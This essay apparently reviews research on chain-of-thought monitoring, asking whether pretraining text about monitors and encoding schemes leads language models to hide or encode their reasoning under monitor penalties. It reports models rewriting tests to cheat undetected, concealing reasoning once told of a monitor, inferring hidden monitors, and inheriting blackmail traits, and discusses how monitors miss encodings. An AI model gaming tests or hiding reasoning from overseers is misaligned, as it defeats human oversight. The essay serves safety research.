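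The examples that Anwar and colleagues published give the reader's explanation some support. In several, the model justifies its denial with a rule that only public notices count, and it sometimes mentions the internal reports it is setting aside. They had also told the monitor not to flag reasoning merely because it referred to policy or to withholding internal details. "Undetected" therefore means that the reasoning did not meet a strict definition of planned deception, and a careful reader might well have been suspicious of the same text.

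Further training largely reversed the concealment. Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model when its chain of thought was informative about its own answer. For each prompt, they sampled several chains of thought with their answers. Let $p$ be the probability of an answer after its own chain, $\bar p$ its average probability across all the sampled chains, and $L$ its length in tokens. The reward was

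$$r=\frac{1}{L}\log\frac{p}{\bar p}.$$

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5 on average across all the chains. The reward is then $\ln 1.8$, or about 0.59. A chain that would fit any answer equally well gets a reward of zero.

A model could also earn this reward by inventing a code, such as by letting a harmless phrase stand for "no". To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought, as it would if it gave old words new meanings. After 700 steps, denials had fallen to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. The same method raised detection from 1.4% to 37.4% in a different model, which had learned to conceal its cheating under a monitor's penalty. The method can therefore work whether text or a penalty caused the concealment, and the effect of the documents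 was not permanent.

### Documents and a penalty together

Haskins and colleagues also combined the documents with RL. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on programming problems that a model could pass by rewriting the tests, with a penalty of 0.5 whenever a monitor found reasoning about rewriting them. Copies trained on documents about this monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls, on average over five runs. If the controls took 100 steps to reach a given rate of undetected cheating, these copies would have taken roughly 60 to 70, depending on the definition of "faster".

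The penalty was the same for both groups, so the documents caused the difference. This is good evidence against the pure penalty explanation, at least for how soon concealment appears. It is weaker evidence about whether concealment appears at all, because the controls were also moving toward it.

Both groups began with similar rates of undetected cheating, but RL could still have amplified a difference in what the models already sampled. Suppose both copies cheat in 1% of attempts before RL, and 10% of the control copy's cheating is silent, compared with 30% of the monitor-aware copy's. Their rates of undetected cheating would be 0.1% and 0.3%, which a small test could easily fail to distinguish, but RL would have three times as many silent examples to reinforce in the monitor-aware copy. To settle this, researchers would have to measure what share of the early cheating is silent, as Google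 did in its accidental run.

The size of these effects is probably a poor guide to ordinary pretraining, where text about monitoring is much more diluted. When Tice and colleagues added more writing about misaligned AI to the pretraining text itself, the rate at which their base models chose a misaligned action rose only from 45% to 51%, even on questions that had matching documents in the added text. They measured choices rather than concealment, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

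### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied pretraining text about encodings independently of pressure from a monitor. Doing so would require two newly invented schemes, A and B, that preserve a model's accuracy equally well and that the monitor misses equally often. Researchers would continue pretraining one base model on three versions of the same text, one describing A, one describing B and one describing neither. Each version would contain the same amount of material about monitors, so that the models differed only in what they had read about the schemes. Researchers would then run the same RL on each resulting model, with and without the monitor's penalty.

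The problems would have to be hard enough that the model needed to write its reasoning down. On easier ones, omission would probably win in every penalised run and the experiment would reveal nothing about encodings. Before RL, the researchers would count how often each scheme appeared in a large number of samples. During RL, they would record which scheme appeared, at what step, and whether omission came first. The three explanations predict different results:

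| Training text | Monitor pressure | If penalties alone matter | If text alone matters | If text and penalties work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scheme | None | No encoding | No encoding | No encoding |
| Scheme A | None | No encoding | A appears | A stays about as rare as before RL |
| Neither scheme | Penalty | An encoding, possibly different in each run | No encoding | Familiar rewording first, A or B late or never |
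| Scheme A | Penalty | Same as with neither scheme | A, about as often as without the penalty | A, sooner and more often than B |
| Scheme B | Penalty | Same as with neither scheme | B, about as often as without the penalty | B, sooner and more often than A |

Using two schemes, A and B, can show whether the training text gives models a particular code or only the idea of encoding. Suppose models trained on text about A adopted B as often as A, but adopted an encoding sooner than models trained on text about neither. The text would then have given them the idea of encoding without determining the code, and the joint proposal would be wrong about which encoding appears.

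The experiment wouldn't need many runs to detect a strong effect. If the text had no influence and each penalised run were equally likely to end in A or B, the chance that all ten runs, five for each scheme, would match their text is 1 in 1,024. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

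Another version of the experiment could replace the description of each scheme with worked examples of reasoning that uses it. GPT-4's results on common ciphers and the symbol-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues both suggest that examples would have more effect than descriptions.

### When two causes multiply

Even complete results from such an experiment might not show whether text or penalties are the main source of encodings. Suppose a model that has neither read about a scheme nor been trained against a monitor encodes its reasoning in 0.01% of attempts. If reading about the scheme multiplies that rate by 20 and the monitor's penalty multiplies it by 50, the rate is 0.2% with the text alone, 0.5% with the penalty alone and 10% with both.

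Removing the text lowers the encoding rate from 10% to 0.5%, so the text seems to account for 95% of the encoding. Removing the penalty instead lowers the rate from 10% to 0.2%, so the penalty seems to account for 98%. Both calculations are correct, even though the two shares add up to 193%.

Starting with neither the text nor the penalty and adding them one at a time doesn't show how much the text contributes, because the answer depends on the order. The text adds 0.19 of the total rise of 9.99 percentage points (about 2%) if it comes first, and 9.5 points (about 95%) if it comes after the penalty.

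If the effects of the text and the penalty simply added up, the rate with both would be about 0.7%, and each cause would have a definite share. The runs with both matter most in the crossed experiment because they would show whether the question of which cause is the main source has an answer.

A more useful question for developers is how much a given change would reduce encoding in their own models. In this example, removing either cause eliminates at least 95% of it. Removing the penalty is usually easier, because a developer decides what its training rewards but gets most of its pretraining text from what other people write online. However, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all applied such pressure by accident, and a developer can't remove a penalty it doesn't know about.

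### Models that can reshape their reasoning

How much pretraining text matters also depends on how easily a model can adopt a convention it has seldom or never read about. Controllability, a model's ability to change its chain of thought on request, gives some indication of this. OpenAI measures controllability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters.

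Bishop (2026) reported that the 13 models in OpenAI's March 2026 study obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of instructions about how to write their reasoning. By September, OpenAI had found that among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, with control weakening over longer stretches of reasoning. Astra could solve a physics problem while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning, and it could answer a question correctly while filling its reasoning with an unrelated scene.

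Haskins and colleagues found that the models with the most control were also the best at concealment after reading about a monitor. Across their eight models, the correlation between controllability and the drop in detection was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when they left out instructions that only concerned individual letters, such as changes of case. With eight models, the 95% interval for the 0.80 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. More capable models may also be better at both control and concealment for other reasons.

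A model like Astra may not need training documents to learn about its monitor. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, but far fewer when an added message told Astra about the monitor. Although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, it wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack. A similar message made little difference when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge.

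Astra's controllability hasn't yet allowed it to hide reasoning that it needs. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming task, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. Obeying a rule about capital letters changes how the text looks, but anyone can still understand it. A code must also hide the meaning from the monitor while the model continues to use it.

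If models gain that ability, text about particular schemes will probably matter less. Suppose a model tries a well-described scheme in 1 attempt in 10,000 and each of 1,000 undescribed schemes in 1 attempt in 10 million, so it tries the undescribed schemes as often in total as the described one. If it reasons correctly 20% of the time in the described scheme but only 0.1% of the time in the others, its successes in the described scheme will outnumber its successes in all the others by 200 to 1. If it reasons correctly 60% of the time in every scheme, the two totals will be equal.

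RL would then find some encoding about as easily without the description, and pretraining text would have much less influence on which one it found. The description could still matter by leading the model to try an encoding at all. So controllability does more to weaken the claim that text affects which encoding appears than the claim that text affects whether one appears.

### What one publication adds

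The effect of publishing a scheme depends heavily on how much text about it already exists. Base64, for example, appears throughout the web. If a million documents contain it, another paper adds one part in a million, so withholding that paper would make no practical difference.

A new scheme is different because the first description adds text where there was none. But a paper of 15,000 tokens is one part in a billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The small models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained couldn't transfer their reasoning to a new setting when text about that setting made up one part in a thousand of their pretraining data. Large models learn from much less, and other people's summaries and code may repeat the paper's content many times. Even so, a single description is much less than any amount researchers have shown to work.

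If the same researchers release a dataset of 100,000 worked examples of 500 tokens each, they add 50 million tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as the paper. Gandhi and colleagues changed what a Llama model could learn with only 8.3 million tokens of suitable text just before RL. A developer that included the dataset in mid-training, perhaps because it looked like useful reasoning practice, could give a model enough examples to make the scheme part of its seed set. Researchers could publish how a scheme works and how to detect it while restricting access to such datasets.

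Incident reports raise the same issue for knowledge about monitors. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, points out that without filtering, future models will be pretrained on detailed post-mortems of the Hugging Face incident, but he considers it unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. Withholding the post-mortems would also make it harder for other developers to learn what went wrong.

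### Keeping text out of pretraining

Developers could instead leave such material public and remove it from their own training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed excluding the main forums for alignment research and machine-learning papers, either by agreement among developers or by one developer acting alone. It also discussed canary strings, unique markers that authors place in a document so that developers can find and exclude it. The strings protect only the documents that carry them, and only if developers check for them.

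More recently, Cam Tice's *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (2026) suggested the narrower step of removing details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Tice expects this to make reasoning about graders less useful to a model and to help developers catch alignment failures in the short term. Tice acknowledges that the argument rests mostly on intuition, and Geodesic is now running experiments on it.

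Filtering training text can remove knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with and without text relevant to subverting safety measures, and found that filtering greatly reduced this knowledge while leaving general knowledge of machine learning intact. Anthropic had a similar result with information about weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a test case and found that filtering works better on larger models. For their largest models, removing individual tokens slowed learning in the filtered subject so much that matching an unfiltered model would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

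Filtering pretraining text may remove knowledge of a subject more easily than the ability to use a code. A model usually can't deduce a fact about a virus that it has never read, but it can perform a letter substitution it has never read about if it knows the alphabet and can follow a rule, and nobody would filter out either of those. Filtered information can also reach a model after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous biology, yet could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. An agent that can search the web could likewise read about an encoding scheme.

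Filtering also would not reliably prevent a model from learning that it is monitored. *Noticing the Watcher* gave AI agents a series of tasks, told them that their reasoning was private, and stopped any attempt in which a hidden monitor flagged the reasoning as suspicious. Leading models inferred from these interruptions alone that a monitor existed.

Filtering also has drawbacks. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter argued that a model needs to know about imperfect rewards to avoid learning the wrong lesson from them. Tice and colleagues replied that they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from pretraining. They worried that models would understand AI less well, and so be worse at helping with alignment research or advising policymakers. They had found adding text about well-behaved AI systems much more effective. Cam Tice's later proposal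 avoids part of this objection because it would remove details of particular tests and monitors but keep general discussion.

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects to the technique more broadly, because classifiers that remove dangerous knowledge can also remove history or political opinion, and because someone who alters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The objection is weaker against a developer that excludes descriptions of its own monitors than against one that excludes whole fields of research.

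### Earlier models as a source

Removing human writing about encodings would still leave the output of earlier models in the training text. Developers train new models on older ones' reasoning, and habits such as writing "wait" can spread this way. Filtering that output seems simple in principle, since a developer could delete every example with the unwanted habit.

In practice, filtering out the examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up from training on example responses, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the responses removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The traits apparently came from the model that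 wrote the responses and were spread across many examples. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) likewise describes traits that pass from one model to another even after researchers remove the documents that obviously display them.

Nobody has shown that an encoding can spread in this way. Unlike a general tendency such as willingness to blackmail, a precise code may need visible examples, because a model has to learn what each term stands for. But an encoding would also be unusually hard to filter out, because the filter would have to decipher it to recognise it. A developer worried about inherited codes would do better to choose carefully which models write its training examples than to rely on deleting suspicious examples.

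### What monitors gain from publication

The people who build monitors also read published research. In the test where models had to hide confidential figures in a document, OpenAI's monitor did better against Astra than against Sol because Astra's standard formats were easier to notice than Sol's methods. If models tend to start with codes that are common in text, developers can work out in advance what to look for, and could start with a list of common schemes.

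Publishing a paper on an encoding can reduce its undetected use even if the paper makes the encoding more common. As a rough illustration, suppose a model uses an encoding in 1% of attempts and monitors catch half of those, leaving 0.5% of attempts undetected. If a paper raises use to 1.2% but lets monitors catch 80%, only 0.24% go undetected. At that detection rate, the paper would do more harm than good only if it raised use above 2.5%. Such a rise is unlikely for a scheme that is already widespread on the web. It is more plausible for one that has not appeared in any model's training data, especially if the paper comes with thousands of worked examples and no reliable way to detect the scheme.

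The calculation also assumes that developers use the improved monitor only to watch the model. If they include its output in the reward, RL will favour whichever encodings the monitor still misses, and the published list of schemes will no longer help developers find them.
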